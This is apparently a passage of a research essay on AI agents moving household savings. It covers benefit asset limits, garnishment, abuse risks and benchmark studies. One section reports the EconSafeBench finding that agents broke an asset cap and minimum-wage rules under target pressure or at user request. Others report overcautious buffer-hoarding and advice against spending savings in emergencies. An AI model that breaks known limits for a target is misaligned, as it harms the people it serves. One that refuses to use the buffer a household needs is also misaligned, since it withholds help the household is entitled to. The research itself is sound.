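In the breakdown example, being $1,000 short costs $3,000, so *h* is 3. With rates of 22% on the debt and 4% on savings, the household should keep enough savings that the chance of needing more is 6% a year. If being short usually meant only an awkward call to ask a relative for money, *h* might be 0.2. The household could then accept a 90% chance of running short each year and put nearly all its savings toward the debt.

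### Finding the right buffer for one person

To estimate *N*, an agent would need a record of the person's emergencies over several years, including what each one cost and whether a card could have paid for it. It would also need to know what might cause the next ones, such as an old car, a failing boiler or an insecure job. The history of the person's credit limits would help show whether they are likely to be able to borrow when an emergency comes, and it would also help to know whether a relative could lend them money.

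The harm from running short is harder to find in records. A bank statement may show a late fee but not a lost shift or an argument with a landlord. Two people with identical accounts could need very different buffers because one can take a bus to work and the other can't.

Even one person's complete records wouldn't be enough to estimate a rare risk. An emergency with a one-in-ten chance of happening each year will be absent from three years of records 73% of the time. An agent would have to start from what happened to many similar households, then adjust for what it knows about this one.

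Researchers could improve that starting point with an experiment in which agents repay different amounts of card debt for households that agree to take part. Randomly chosen groups might keep $800, $2,600 or all $5,000 of their savings. Unlike the proposed experiment on labelled savings, this one shouldn't guarantee that people can borrow the money back, because the buffer is meant to protect them when they can't. Researchers would need to compensate anyone who suffered serious harm, but only after recording what happened.

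Researchers should follow the households for at least two years and count interest, fees, missed payments, lost earnings and new borrowing. They should also record every emergency that people paid for without trouble, because emergencies covered by savings rarely show up in data on fees and defaults. The results would show which kinds of household do better with more cash, and an agent could then compare a new customer's household with the most similar ones in the study.

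## Limits set by benefit rules, contracts and other people

Some people would lose their income if they kept a sensible savings buffer. Supplemental Security Income (SSI) is a US benefit for people with little money who are disabled, blind or at least 65. A single person who starts a month with more than $2,000 in savings and other countable resources gets no SSI for that month. For a couple, the limit is $3,000. According to Justice in Aging's *The Supplemental Security Income (SSI) Resource Limit and Common Solutions* (2026), these limits date from 1989 and make it hard for recipients to deal with emergencies. The maximum federal payment is $994 a month (ABLE National Resource Center, 2026), so a single recipient can save only about two months' benefit.

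An agent that knew a benefit recipient's wishes perfectly could still do her serious harm. She might want a higher interest rate and not care which account holds her money, but the limit set by benefit rules applies whatever she wants.

### How a better interest rate can end a benefit

The Social Security Administration, which runs SSI, adds up what a person owns at the start of each month. It leaves out their home, one vehicle and many other things listed in its *Understanding Supplemental Security Income SSI Resources* (2026). These include up to $100,000 in an ABLE account, a tax-advantaged savings account for people whose disability began before they turned 46.

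Suppose a woman who receives the full SSI benefit of $994 a month has $1,400 in checking at the end of May and $6,000 in an ABLE account earning 1%. On 28 May her agent moves $1,000 from the ABLE account to an ordinary savings account at 4%, which earns her an extra $2.50 a month. On 1 June she has $2,400 in countable resources, so she loses her June benefit. She will keep losing the benefit until she starts a month with $2,000 or less, and after 12 months without it her eligibility ends. Where Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, depends on receiving SSI, she loses that too.

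Whether a withdrawal counts depends on its purpose and its date:

| What the agent does with the $1,000 | Countable on 1 June | SSI for June |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it in the ABLE account | $1,400 | $994 |
| Moves it to savings on 28 May | $2,400 | $0 |
| Moves it to checking on 28 May and pays the rent on 2 June | $2,400 | $0 |
| Moves it to checking and pays the rent, both on 2 June | $1,400 | $994 |
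| Moves it to checking on 28 May for medical treatment in September | $1,400 | $994 |

The last row follows from the Social Security Administration's instructions to its staff, *Achieving a Better Life Experience (ABLE) Accounts* (2026). Money withdrawn for a disability-related expense other than housing stays exempt while the person can identify it and still intends to spend it that way. If the woman cancelled her treatment in July and kept the money in checking, it would count from 1 August. An agent can find the dates and amounts in her records, but it has to ask her how she intends to spend the money.

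If the agent noticed its mistake on 30 May, it could return the money to the ABLE account in time. Giving the $1,000 to her sister could make things worse, because people who give resources away can lose SSI for up to 36 months.

The same instructions describe Paul, who has $101,000 in an ABLE account and $1,500 in checking. His countable resources are $2,500, so his SSI payments stop, but he keeps Medicaid because the ABLE account caused the excess. An agent might try to help by moving the extra $1,000 into checking. If the money was still there at the start of the next month, his countable resources would still be $2,500, but all of it would be in checking, so he would lose Medicaid as well.

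Some exemptions from SSI's asset limit expire. A federal tax refund is exempt for 12 months, and back payments of Social Security or SSI are exempt for nine. A recipient who leaves a $3,000 refund untouched could therefore lose her benefit a year later.

The Social Security Administration (SSA) suspended Supplemental Security Income (SSI) payments for excess resources 81,116 times in 2025, about 11 times for every 1,000 recipients, according to its *SSI Annual Statistical Report, 2025*. Some people had more than one suspension. The figures don't show how many suspensions followed a transfer, and they leave out people who stay under the limit by never building up savings. The SSA Office of the Inspector General lists financial accounts among the leading causes of SSI overpayments, which recipients usually have to repay.

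### When the benefit rule favours paying off debt

Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, reduces payments more gradually as savings rise. Under the government's guidance, *Universal Credit*, savings below £6,000 have no effect. Above that, each £250, or part of £250, takes £4.35 off the monthly payment. Someone with more than £16,000 usually gets nothing.

Over a year, the reduction comes to about 21% of the savings between the two thresholds, far more than any savings account pays. This makes the textbook case for repaying expensive debt much stronger. Suppose a claimant has £8,000 in savings and owes £2,000 on a credit card at 21.45%. Using savings to repay the debt saves her £429 a year in interest and raises her Universal Credit by £34.80 a month, or about £418 a year. The guidance doesn't allow debts to be subtracted from savings, but it does allow claimants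 to use savings to repay them.

UK rules on means-tested benefits don't allow claimants to move money elsewhere to get more benefit. If an agent sent £2,000 of a claimant's savings to her brother for that purpose, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) could treat her as still having it, and might prosecute her. An agent told to maximise her income could find the £6,000 savings threshold but miss this rule.

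Even a small withdrawal from a pension can end a person's benefit payments. *Pension freedoms and DWP benefits* (2015) explains that DWP doesn't count an untouched pension pot for people below the qualifying age for Pension Credit, a benefit for older people, but counts money they withdraw as income or capital. Suppose a 58-year-old has £15,000 in savings, which reduces her benefit from £600 a month to £443.40. If her agent moves £1,500 from her pension to her savings and DWP treats it as capital, she has £16,500 and receives nothing.

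The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) can require a bank to report accounts that receive certain benefits if the holder has more than £16,000 across their accounts at that bank, under its *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026). DWP had issued its first notice by 2 November, according to the UK Parliament written answer *Social Security Benefits* (2026).

An agent could trigger a report without affecting the claimant's entitlement. Suppose a claimant keeps £5,000 of ordinary savings at one bank and £12,000 of recent injury compensation at another. The compensation doesn't count for the first year, but if the agent moves both sums into the account with the best rate, one bank sees £17,000. Citizens Advice Scotland (2026) points out that banks have no clear way to identify and exclude exempt money. The code rules out automatic decisions based on these reports, but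 the claimant may still have to explain where the money came from.

### How a transfer can expose benefits to creditors

In the United States, a creditor who wins a lawsuit over an unpaid debt can get a garnishment order, which requires the bank to hand over money from the debtor's account. Federal law protects Social Security, SSI, veterans' benefits and some other payments from most creditors. Since 2011, banks have had to protect part of this money automatically if it arrived by direct deposit.

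The Federal Reserve's *Garnishment of Accounts Containing Federal Benefit Payments (31 CFR 212)* sets out the procedure. The bank first checks whether the order comes from the federal government or a state child support agency, in which case the automatic protection doesn't apply. Otherwise it looks back two months for federal benefits paid directly into each account and calculates

$$\text{protected amount} = \min(\text{benefits deposited},\ \text{current balance})$$

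The bank can't freeze the protected amount, and the customer doesn't have to claim the protection. But the bank must review each account separately and must not trace money from one to another. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *New Compliance Requirements Under the Garnishment Rule* gives the example of a customer who receives a $500 benefit in one account and moves $300 to a second. None of the $300 is automatically protected there.

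Suppose a retired man receives $1,500 a month in Social Security and has $3,000 in checking, all of it protected from garnishment. If an agent moves $2,000 into savings at 4%, he earns $6.67 a month in interest. If a garnishment order then arrives, the bank protects only the $1,000 still in checking and can freeze the $2,000 in savings. That money may still be legally exempt, but he would have to go to court to get it back, perhaps while his rent was due.

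The agent can avoid this without knowing whether anyone has sued him. It can usually recognise federal benefits from the deposit descriptions and leave up to two months' worth in the account that receives them. At 4% interest, that costs him at most $120 a year. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Can a debt collector take my federal benefits* explains that anything above two months' worth has no automatic protection in either account, so moving the excess doesn't reduce what the bank must protect.

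### Fees, penalties and insurance limits

Account conditions are easier for an agent to find because the bank publishes them. If a checking account charges $12 in any month when the balance falls below $1,500, moving $1,000 out to earn $3.33 a month is a mistake if it triggers the fee. But an early withdrawal penalty can be worth paying. If the household's $5,000 were in a one-year certificate of deposit with a penalty of three months' interest, withdrawing it would cost $50. The household would recover that within a month by using the money to repay its card.

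Deposit insurance matters only for large balances. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation covers $250,000 per depositor, per bank, in each ownership category, and the British scheme covers £120,000 per person at each authorised firm. An agent that combined $180,000 at one bank with $120,000 at another to earn the better rate could leave $50,000 uninsured. In Britain, two brands sometimes share one authorisation, so an agent can't tell from their names whether deposits are covered separately.

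### Money that other people have a claim on

The names on an account can mislead an agent about who owns the money, but benefit agencies give them great weight. If someone on SSI shares an account with a person who isn't on SSI, the Social Security Administration presumes that all the money belongs to the recipient. The recipient can challenge this with account records and statements from both holders, under the agency's *How funds held in financial institution accounts are counted*. Recipients can't challenge the presumption that they own the money in an account held in their name alone.

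The Social Security Administration's *Spotlight on Financial Institution Accounts* (2025) describes a mother who receives SSI for herself and a separate benefit for her child, both paid into her own account. The $2,200 balance puts her over SSI's resource limit, even though some of the money is for the child. The agency advises opening a correctly titled account for the child. An agent that closed such an account to simplify the family's finances and moved the money into the mother's account would recreate the problem.

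Moving savings between family members can also reduce Universal Credit, which counts savings held for a child if they are in a parent's name but not if they are in the child's. If a parent already has £6,000 and an agent moves £3,000 from the child's account into the parent's to earn an extra 3% a year, the family gains £7.50 a month in interest but loses £52.20 a month in benefit.

Some people hold money that they have a legal duty to use for someone else. A representative payee manages Social Security or SSI payments for someone who can't manage them, and must spend the money on that person's needs and save what is left, according to Social Security Administration (2023). Using those savings to pay off the payee's own credit card would be misuse of someone else's money, even if it saved interest and the payee approved it.

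People usually support relatives without a contract. Someone who sends $300 a month to a parent abroad won't owe a late fee for missing a payment, so an agent looking for spare cash might treat the money as optional even though the parent relies on it for rent. The agent can find the past payments but has to ask whether the person has promised to continue. If the sender receives SSI, the agent should also check the rules on gifts, because the Social Security Administration's *Spotlight on Transfers of Resources* (2026) treats giving away cash as a transfer of resources.

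Many Muslims believe that their faith forbids both paying and receiving interest, and some choose accounts that pay none. Their records may look just like those of a depositor who never shopped around. Moving their money into a savings account that pays 4% would be wrong, while repaying a card that charges interest may be more urgent for them than for other people. The agent can ask whether to avoid accounts that pay interest. It doesn't need to ask about religion, and it shouldn't guess someone's religion from their name or donations.

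### When asking can do harm

A question can give away information if someone else reads the person's messages or shares the account:

| Limit | What the agent can look up | What it must ask | Who might see the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit asset tests | Published limits, benefit payments, linked balances | Savings held elsewhere, and what exempt money is for | A partner who doesn't know about the savings |
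| Protection from creditors | Which account receives the benefits | Whether a creditor has sued, if it plans to move protected money | A partner who doesn't know about the debt |
| Account conditions | Fees, penalties and insurance limits | Usually nothing | Usually nobody |
| Joint or held money | The names on the account | Who owns the money | The other account holder |
| Support for family | Past payments | Whether the person has promised more | A partner who objects to the payments |
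| Religious bars on interest | Whether current accounts pay interest | Whether to avoid interest | Relatives with different beliefs |
| Secret savings | Often only a small regular transfer | Nothing, unless the channel is private | An abusive partner |

The last case is the most dangerous. Someone planning to leave an abusive partner may put away $40 a week in an account the partner doesn't know about. An agent could reveal the account by asking what the transfers are for, including it in a monthly summary, or moving the money into a joint account with a better rate. Even a proposal that waits for approval can reveal the account if the partner has access to the person's phone.

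In the earlier calculation, asking about the car fund was worth at most $216 on average, less a minute of someone's time. If there is a 1% chance that the question will reach an abusive partner, asking isn't worthwhile if discovery would cause more than $21,600 of harm. Violence, or losing the chance to leave, could easily be worse than that. The agent should leave the money where it is until it can ask privately.

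The agent could prepare for this by asking everyone at sign-up which accounts to keep out of messages and where to send questions. If it asked only people it suspected were being abused, the question could alert an abusive partner.

The person giving the agent instructions may be abusing the account owner. Someone who controls their partner's phone could tell the agent to find every account in the partner's name and move the money into a joint one. Approval from that phone wouldn't show that the partner had agreed, so the agent should require a fresh login from the owner of any newly discovered account. This won't protect the owner if the abuser knows the password.

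## Whether an agent can learn the constraints from records or questions

Companies let software read people's bank records and move their money years before AI agents could log in to bank accounts. Hello Digit, a San Francisco company, charged $5 a month for an app that analysed a customer's checking account, estimated how much the customer could spare and moved that amount into savings. The company said the app "never transfers more than you can afford" and guaranteed that it wouldn't cause overdrafts.

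In August 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that Hello Digit's savings app routinely caused overdrafts. Customers complained about them every day and had asked for reimbursement nearly 70,000 times since 2017. Hello Digit had promised to repay the fees but often refused. It also kept much of the interest on customers' savings after saying it wouldn't. The bureau fined the company $2.7 million and ordered it to pay at least $68,145 to customers whose requests it had denied (*Hello Digit, LLC*, 2022). At $35 per fee, that minimum would cover about 1,950 fees, or less than 3% of the requests, so the company had probably paid most of the others or received many that the order didn't cover.

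The bureau alleged that Hello Digit knew its algorithm sometimes relied on old or inaccurate information, and that 1–2% of users had overdrawn because of the service, according to a summary on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles. Hello Digit didn't admit the allegations.

An error rate of 1–2% is hard to achieve. Our household gets paid 24 times a year, so an agent that leaves it short in only one pay period out of 100 will still do so at least once in about 21% of years. To lower that yearly chance to 2%, the agent could leave the household short in only about one pay period in 1,200, which would raise its margin for everyday spending from $294 to about $400. If the bureau's figure covers a single year, the algorithm was already fairly cautious, and it still produced complaints every day because it had so many customers.

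A larger margin helps much less if the balance is so old that it still includes rent the household has already paid. An agent can avoid this by logging in to check the balance just before each transfer.

### Whether agents notice what nobody told them

Besides balances and transactions, AI agents can use account names, emails, calendars and general knowledge of what people usually mean by a car fund. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested whether agents use clues like these. They wrote 205 scenarios in which a phone assistant gets a simple request with unstated requirements.

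In one example, a user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so they can each wear one while listening to a podcast. The phone is set to play different sound in the left and right ears, and the volume is higher on one side. A good assistant would check these settings without being told to, and change them so that both people can hear everything.

The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios, compared with 39.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 27.3% for the best model with freely downloadable weights. On average, GPT-5.2-pro met 73% of the requirements in a scenario. If a typical scenario had four requirements and the model missed them independently, it would have met all four in only about 28% of scenarios. Its misses therefore seem to be concentrated in some scenarios, as they would be if it either understood a situation or misread it.

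Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 attempts that met some requirements but not others. Agents often acted before looking for relevant information. They also switched on a feature without the settings it depended on, or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary. A bank agent would make the first of these mistakes if it saw $2,900 in checking and moved $1,000 without opening last year's statements.

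The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, so the 48.3% doesn't show how often agents fail at everyday requests. The agents also couldn't ask the user anything. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better, although later models in that group didn't always improve on earlier ones. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of scenarios, GPT-5.1 20.5% and GPT-5.2 33.7%. Letting models think for longer added at most 1.5 percentage points.

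Sometimes an agent has the relevant fact and doesn't use it. Song and colleagues built 6,962 tasks around the long chat histories of invented users, in which only about one turn in 100 is relevant to the task. In their main example, a user who likes spicy food has recently had a wisdom tooth removed and asks the agent to order dinner. Agents typically order something spicy, even though they can recall the extraction when asked about it. A bank agent could similarly read an email about unpaid leave in March and still treat March's pay as certain.

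Giving a small model a fixed procedure improved its score more than switching to a much larger model did. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 67.6 on these tasks by itself, and the much larger GPT-5.1 scored 69.2. The small model scored 78.7 when software made it search the history from several angles, extract the user's preferences and plan how to apply them before acting. A bank agent could follow a similar procedure before each large transfer, searching for coming bills, earmarked money and changes in income. AI models wrote the histories and graded the results, so the gain may be smaller with real people.

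An agent's memories of a person can also conflict. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, wrote 541 cases in which the stored facts don't support a single answer. A preference may depend on the situation or keep changing, or two sources may disagree, as when an insurer's written policy contradicts an exception that someone agreed by phone. The five models tested were better at recognising these conflicts than at asking a useful question or making their advice suitably tentative.

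Performance also fell when software had to extract the memories from conversations. The software often recorded a fact without recording when the person said it, the context, or the source. An agent using such a memory might have a record that the savings are for a car, but not that the household said so two years ago, before buying one.

### Whether agents keep to limits they know about

An agent may break even a known limit to reach a target. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, gave eight models jobs such as managing a portfolio, setting wages and pricing deliveries. Their benchmark, EconSafeBench, has 828 cases and scores most of them by the trades and payments the agent makes. In some cases the agent has only a performance target, while in others the user asks it to break a rule.

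The results for two of the rules show how much this matters. One caps how much of a fund can go into a single risky asset, and the other is the legal minimum wage. The table gives the percentage of agents' actions that broke each rule:

| Model | Asset cap, target only | Asset cap, user asks for a breach | Minimum wage, target only | Minimum wage, user asks for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 44 |
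| GLM-5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen3-Max | 19 | 0 | 2 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31 | 0 | 7 | 82 |
| o3-mini | 55 | 0 | 3 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94 | 0 | 25 | 100 |

Every model refused to exceed the asset cap when the user asked outright, but two exceeded it more than 90% of the time when they had only a return target. The pattern reversed for the minimum wage, so agents aren't always safer when someone openly asks them to break a rule. The household's instruction to "put my spare cash to work" resembles the cases with only a target, so testing whether the agent refuses harmful requests would be little help in predicting how it will treat the car fund.

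These percentages exclude cases in which the agent did nothing. GLM-5 took no action in 71% of the cases where a user asked it to pay less than the minimum wage, so it is safer than its 57% suggests but also less useful.

Ling and colleagues also ran the agents for 30 periods and raised the target every ten. All eight kept to the asset cap in the first ten periods. In the next ten, when no permitted trade could reach the target, an average of 87.5% of their trades broke it. Agents with a fixed target never broke the cap. GPT-5.4, which broke it in only 2% of the separate cases, broke it every time once the target became unreachable. A company that tested a bank agent for a few months, then told it to earn more interest every quarter, could therefore see it break limits it had kept during the test. With the minimum wage, though, three of the eight models never paid too little, even under the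 highest pressure.

In a central-bank experiment that produced more cautious behaviour, Aldasoro and Desai (2025, *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*) asked OpenAI's o3 model to act as a bank's cash manager. The model had $10 available and two $1 payments waiting, and might have to make an urgent $10 payment in the next period. In all ten runs, it delayed the small payments and kept the full $10.

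The model also waited in every run when the chance of the urgent payment was only 0.5%, and in seven of ten runs when it was 0.1%. At 0.5%, waiting makes sense only if delaying a dollar of the urgent payment is at least 40 times as costly as delaying a dollar of the ordinary ones. The prompt gave no costs. The model may have assumed very high ones, but it seems more likely to have followed a simple rule to protect the buffer. A household agent with the same rule would keep far too much cash in checking.

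The model made a mistake in a harder version. It again had $10 and faced a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment, but this time payments of $1 and $2 were waiting, and there was a 90% chance of receiving $2. In nine of ten runs, it sent the $1 payment and held the $2 payment. Sending the $2 payment instead would have been no riskier. If the incoming money arrived, the bank would still have $10 for the urgent payment, and if it didn't, sending even $1 would leave the bank short.

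None of these tests involved household accounts. EconSafeBench uses limits based on regulations, and Aldasoro and Desai told the model about the possible urgent payment. Their experiment shows that a model can protect a buffer once it knows what the buffer is for, but an agent with access to the household's accounts would first have to learn that purpose.

### What people mention when they ask for advice

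Few people tell the agent that they need cash unless asked. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write requests to a chatbot and kept the responses of 952. Each person described their finances, then asked how much to spend and how to invest. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34% included a dollar amount.

Only 6% of people mentioned liquidity in their requests, according to a keyword count. Liquidity came up in 84% of GPT-5.2's replies, often as a recommendation for an emergency fund.

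An agent can learn almost nothing about whether someone needs cash from their not mentioning liquidity. Suppose half of all people have a pressing need for cash, and only those people ever mention it. If 6% of all people mention it, that is 12% of those who need cash. The chance that someone who says nothing needs cash is then 47%, only slightly below the original 50%.

The model fills this gap with a general rule, such as keeping three to six months of essential expenses. That is better than assuming the person has no need for cash, but it isn't based on that person's circumstances. Three months of our household's expenses would be about $9,000, so an agent that applied the rule strictly would never use the $5,000 to repay the card, even if the household had forgotten about the account and could easily borrow from family in an emergency.

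Choukhmane and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who follow such advice every year from age 22. For each person and year, the simulation picks a request from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status and replaces the respondent's figures with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 responds with advice, which a second model converts into dollar amounts for spending, saving and investing. The simulation then randomly draws the year's pay, job changes and investment returns.

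The advice matched the broad recommendations of life-cycle theory. More than 20% of the respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in savings and investments, but almost all the simulated people had more than that by age 30. Nearly all of them owned shares, mainly through diversified funds, and they held a smaller proportion in shares after about age 45.

GPT-5.2 was much worse at telling people when to use their savings. After a job loss, simulated income fell by about half, and its recommended spending fell by a similar proportion, even though these people had sizeable savings. In the life-cycle model, spending barely falls, because people save partly to get through periods like this. Retired people got similarly cautious advice. More than 98% of the withdrawals GPT-5.2 recommended were 4% of savings or less, while almost nobody in the life-cycle model withdrew so little. Reproducing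 this much saving in the life-cycle model required a discount factor of 1.034, which means caring more about next year's standard of living than this year's.

An agent that followed such advice might correctly identify the household's emergency buffer and then refuse to spend it in an emergency. It needs to know how much to keep and what would justify using the money.

Spending fell less, and for a shorter time, after a job loss when a more detailed request gave the model all the person's figures and told it to act as an adviser trained in life-cycle planning. Adding the figures alone made almost no difference, so missing numbers were not the main problem. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave advice similar to GPT-5.2's, with the same weakness after a job loss.

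The advice also changed when the researchers repeated the same request. Over five attempts, the recommended annual spending had a median standard deviation of $3,220, about 6% of our household's pay. An agent that asked a model for a new plan every week might move money into savings and back for no reason.

How people write their requests also affects the advice they get. Requests from people who hadn't recently used AI for financial advice led to 5.7% less wealth at 60, almost entirely because the model advised them to save less. If agents rely on what people choose to write, people with less practice writing requests may get worse results.

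### Choosing what to ask

An agent can compare possible questions by how much it expects each answer to reduce its uncertainty. It starts with a probability for each possibility and measures its uncertainty by entropy, in bits:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The expected gain from a question *q* is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer *y*:

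$$\text{gain}(q) = H - \sum_y P(y \mid q)\, H(y)$$

where *H*(*y*) is the entropy that remains after that answer.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the household is saving the $5,000 for a car, a 20% chance that it is an emergency buffer, a 10% chance that it belongs to a relative, and a 30% chance that the household has forgotten it. The agent should repay the card only if the household has forgotten the money. The agent could try to reduce its uncertainty about what the money is for, or only about whether to make the transfer. If the household answers accurately, the gains in bits are:

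| Question | Gain about the purpose | Gain about the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Are you still saving for a car? | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Does this money belong to someone else? | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Would you be happy to use this account to pay off the card? | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| What is this money for? | 1.85 | 0.88 |

If the agent wants to learn the money's purpose and can ask only yes-or-no questions, it will ask about the car. But if the household says no, there is still only an even chance that the agent should repay the card. Asking directly about the transfer reveals slightly less about the purpose but settles what to do. The open question does best on both measures if the household gives a clear answer. But someone might just reply "that's the car money", which doesn't reveal whether they still plan to buy one.

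*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses questions by their effect on its recommendations. The system keeps 200 weighted guesses about how much an investor cares about features such as risk, fees and income, and each guess implies a ranking of the available portfolios. For every possible question, the system calculates how each answer would change the weights. It then picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty about the ranking the most, with some adjustments to avoid repetitive or unhelpful questions.

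In GUIDE, a language model phrases each question in ordinary words and interprets free-text replies. A person can choose between two portfolios, say which of two goals matters more, or answer questions about rules that exclude an option altogether. A bank agent would need that last kind of question for an instruction such as "never touch that account".

Two earlier systems, OPEN and PEBOL, both from 2024, also combined language models with explicit probabilities. OPEN has a language model suggest features that people might care about, then chooses informative comparisons between options. PEBOL estimates how much the person would like each option without first working out which features they value. GUIDE instead takes its starting assumptions from a national survey of American investors, and a developer can inspect and edit those assumptions before anyone uses the system.

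Tiwari and colleagues tested these systems on five types of simulated investor, with 75 portfolios to choose from. They measured regret, or how much worse the recommended portfolio is than the best one for that investor. After one question, average regret was 0.278 for GUIDE, 0.678 for OPEN and 0.651 for PEBOL. After five questions, GUIDE's regret was 0.038, more than 90% lower than either older system's. GUIDE also reached its lowest regret about as quickly as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mini did when they chose their own questions, and sometimes more quickly.

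Asking more questions didn't always help. For two of the investors in particular, GUIDE's recommendations improved quickly and then fluctuated, because later questions shifted an estimate that was already good. A simpler version that asked only for comparisons between portfolios improved more slowly but ended with lower regret. The full system therefore needs to stop asking questions early, as it is designed to do outside the experiment.

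Another language model played the investors in this test, and its preferences were hidden and fixed. It never forgot a bill, lost patience or changed its mind, so the results show that the method can find preferences that already exist and don't change. A real household may not have decided what its savings are for until the agent asks. The measure also doesn't account for what is at stake, so an agent would still have to check that the answer is worth the household's time, as in the earlier calculation.

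Starting from a survey makes the first recommendations better, but it also means judging people by their group until they answer. Language models can do this without being told to. When Choukhmane and colleagues added "I am a woman" to a request instead of "I am a man", GPT-5.2 recommended putting about half a percentage point less into diversified shares that year. The effect is small, but an agent handling household cash might guess from someone's age or job that they support a relative or have a secure income, and act on the guess. It would be safer to use group averages to decide what to ask, and to rely on the person's own answer before moving money.

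### When people say one thing and do another

What people say about their money often conflicts with what they do. *High-Stakes Personalization* (Sawant, 2026) describes building an investment assistant called InvestMate. An investor might tell it never to buy more of a share while the price is plunging, then do so whenever markets are volatile. InvestMate stores both the rule and the behaviour, and warns investors when they are about to break their own rules. Sawant also found that facts about an investor go out of date at different speeds. Someone's tolerance for risk may last for months, while a belief about a company's next results lasts for days. This is one developer's account, without trial data.

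An agent doesn't always have to decide whether people's statements or their behavior show their "real" preference, because statements better indicate what the agent may do and behavior better predicts what will happen next. If our household says it spends $30 a day but its records show $45, the agent should use $45 to calculate free cash. If the household says never to touch the car fund but has borrowed from it three times, the agent should still leave the fund alone, because the household may allow itself exceptions that it wouldn't want software to make.

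An agent shouldn't automatically follow a stated rule that is expensive and that the household seems to have forgotten. Suppose someone told the agent two years ago to keep $3,000 in checking, and the balance has since fallen below $1,000 most months without anyone objecting. The agent shouldn't silently drop the rule, but it shouldn't take $2,000 out of savings to enforce it either. It should mention the rule and the recent balances, then ask for a new minimum.

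Standard risk questionnaires wouldn't reveal most of the limits that matter. They ask how people feel about investment losses, a subject people are already fairly willing to discuss. In the survey by Choukhmane and colleagues, 40% of people mentioned their attitude to risk when asking about investments. When they did, GPT-5.2 recommended 2.1 percentage points less in shares but raised the recommended saving rate by only 0.4 points. A retired teacher with a good pension and a shift worker about to take unpaid leave might both describe themselves as cautious, but the teacher could probably spare much more of her cash. Answers about risk also tend to change with recent market returns, as the earlier research on robo-advisers assumes.

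Questions about particular events should work better than questions about general attitudes. If the agent asks "Will your next pay cheque be smaller than usual?", it can later check the answer against the deposit. It has no such check for "How important is financial security to you?", and almost everyone will say that it is important. The agent can also track which kinds of answer turn out to be accurate. If a household's bills are usually 20% higher than its estimates, the agent can add 20% to future estimates.

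The agent should ask only a few questions, because people may tire of them, as they do of approval prompts, and give careless answers that the agent then trusts. In the GUIDE simulations, regret fell by 86% between the first question and the fifth. If household money is similar, a conversation of a few minutes would provide most of the benefit.

### A trial with household accounts

A trial on household accounts could begin without moving any money. Researchers would recruit households willing to share two years of bank records, and interview each adult separately about money set aside for particular purposes, upcoming bills, promises to relatives and what would happen if each account ran low. They would not show the agent the answers.

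The researchers would then show the agent the first year of records and let it choose transfers on dates in the second. Since they know the household's later income and spending, they could replay the following months with those transfers included and count the payments that would have failed. This count would probably be too high, because the household might have spent less after seeing a lower balance. The replay would still reveal whether the agent had overlooked an insurance bill due every six months.

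People may not remember what they intended to do with their savings a year ago, so the replay is less useful for earmarks. For these, the agent should propose transfers from the household's current balances. The household would review each proposal with the researchers, who would explain which account the money comes from and what would be left. Some objections will concern limits that nobody mentioned in the interview, and counting these would show how many constraints people can't list even when asked directly.

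The trial should compare four ways of deciding:

- A fixed rule that leaves all savings alone and moves only checking money above a set margin.
- An agent that sees the records but can't ask anything.
- An agent that sees the records and asks one open question about each account.
- An agent that sees the records and chooses up to five questions for itself.

The researchers could run the fixed rule and the records-only agent on every household. They would have to assign the two kinds of questioning at random, because a question can remind people of a limit and change their later answers. If 10% of households had a harmful transfer with one kind of questioning and 5% with the other, the trial would need about 430 households in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Rare overdrafts are harder to rule out, because even if an agent caused none among 300 households in a year,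 its true rate could be as high as 1%.

The main result should be the interest gained minus the estimated harm, in dollars. Counting only violations would give a perfect score to an agent that never moves any money. User ratings wouldn't be a good substitute either, since in an experiment Sawant cites, people preferred AI advisers with outgoing personalities even when those advisers gave worse advice.

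The households should be a random sample of volunteers, including easy cases, so that the failure rate is informative about ordinary customers. The researchers should also make some replays harder by removing a pay cheque or adding a large repair bill, to see whether the agent releases the buffer when the household needs it. In others, they should raise the agent's interest target every few months, since agents in EconSafeBench kept to the asset cap until the target became unreachable.

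An agent that did well could then move real money for some of the households, in small amounts at first. The researchers should set aside enough money to repay every fee the agent causes. Hello Digit promised to repay such fees but often didn't.
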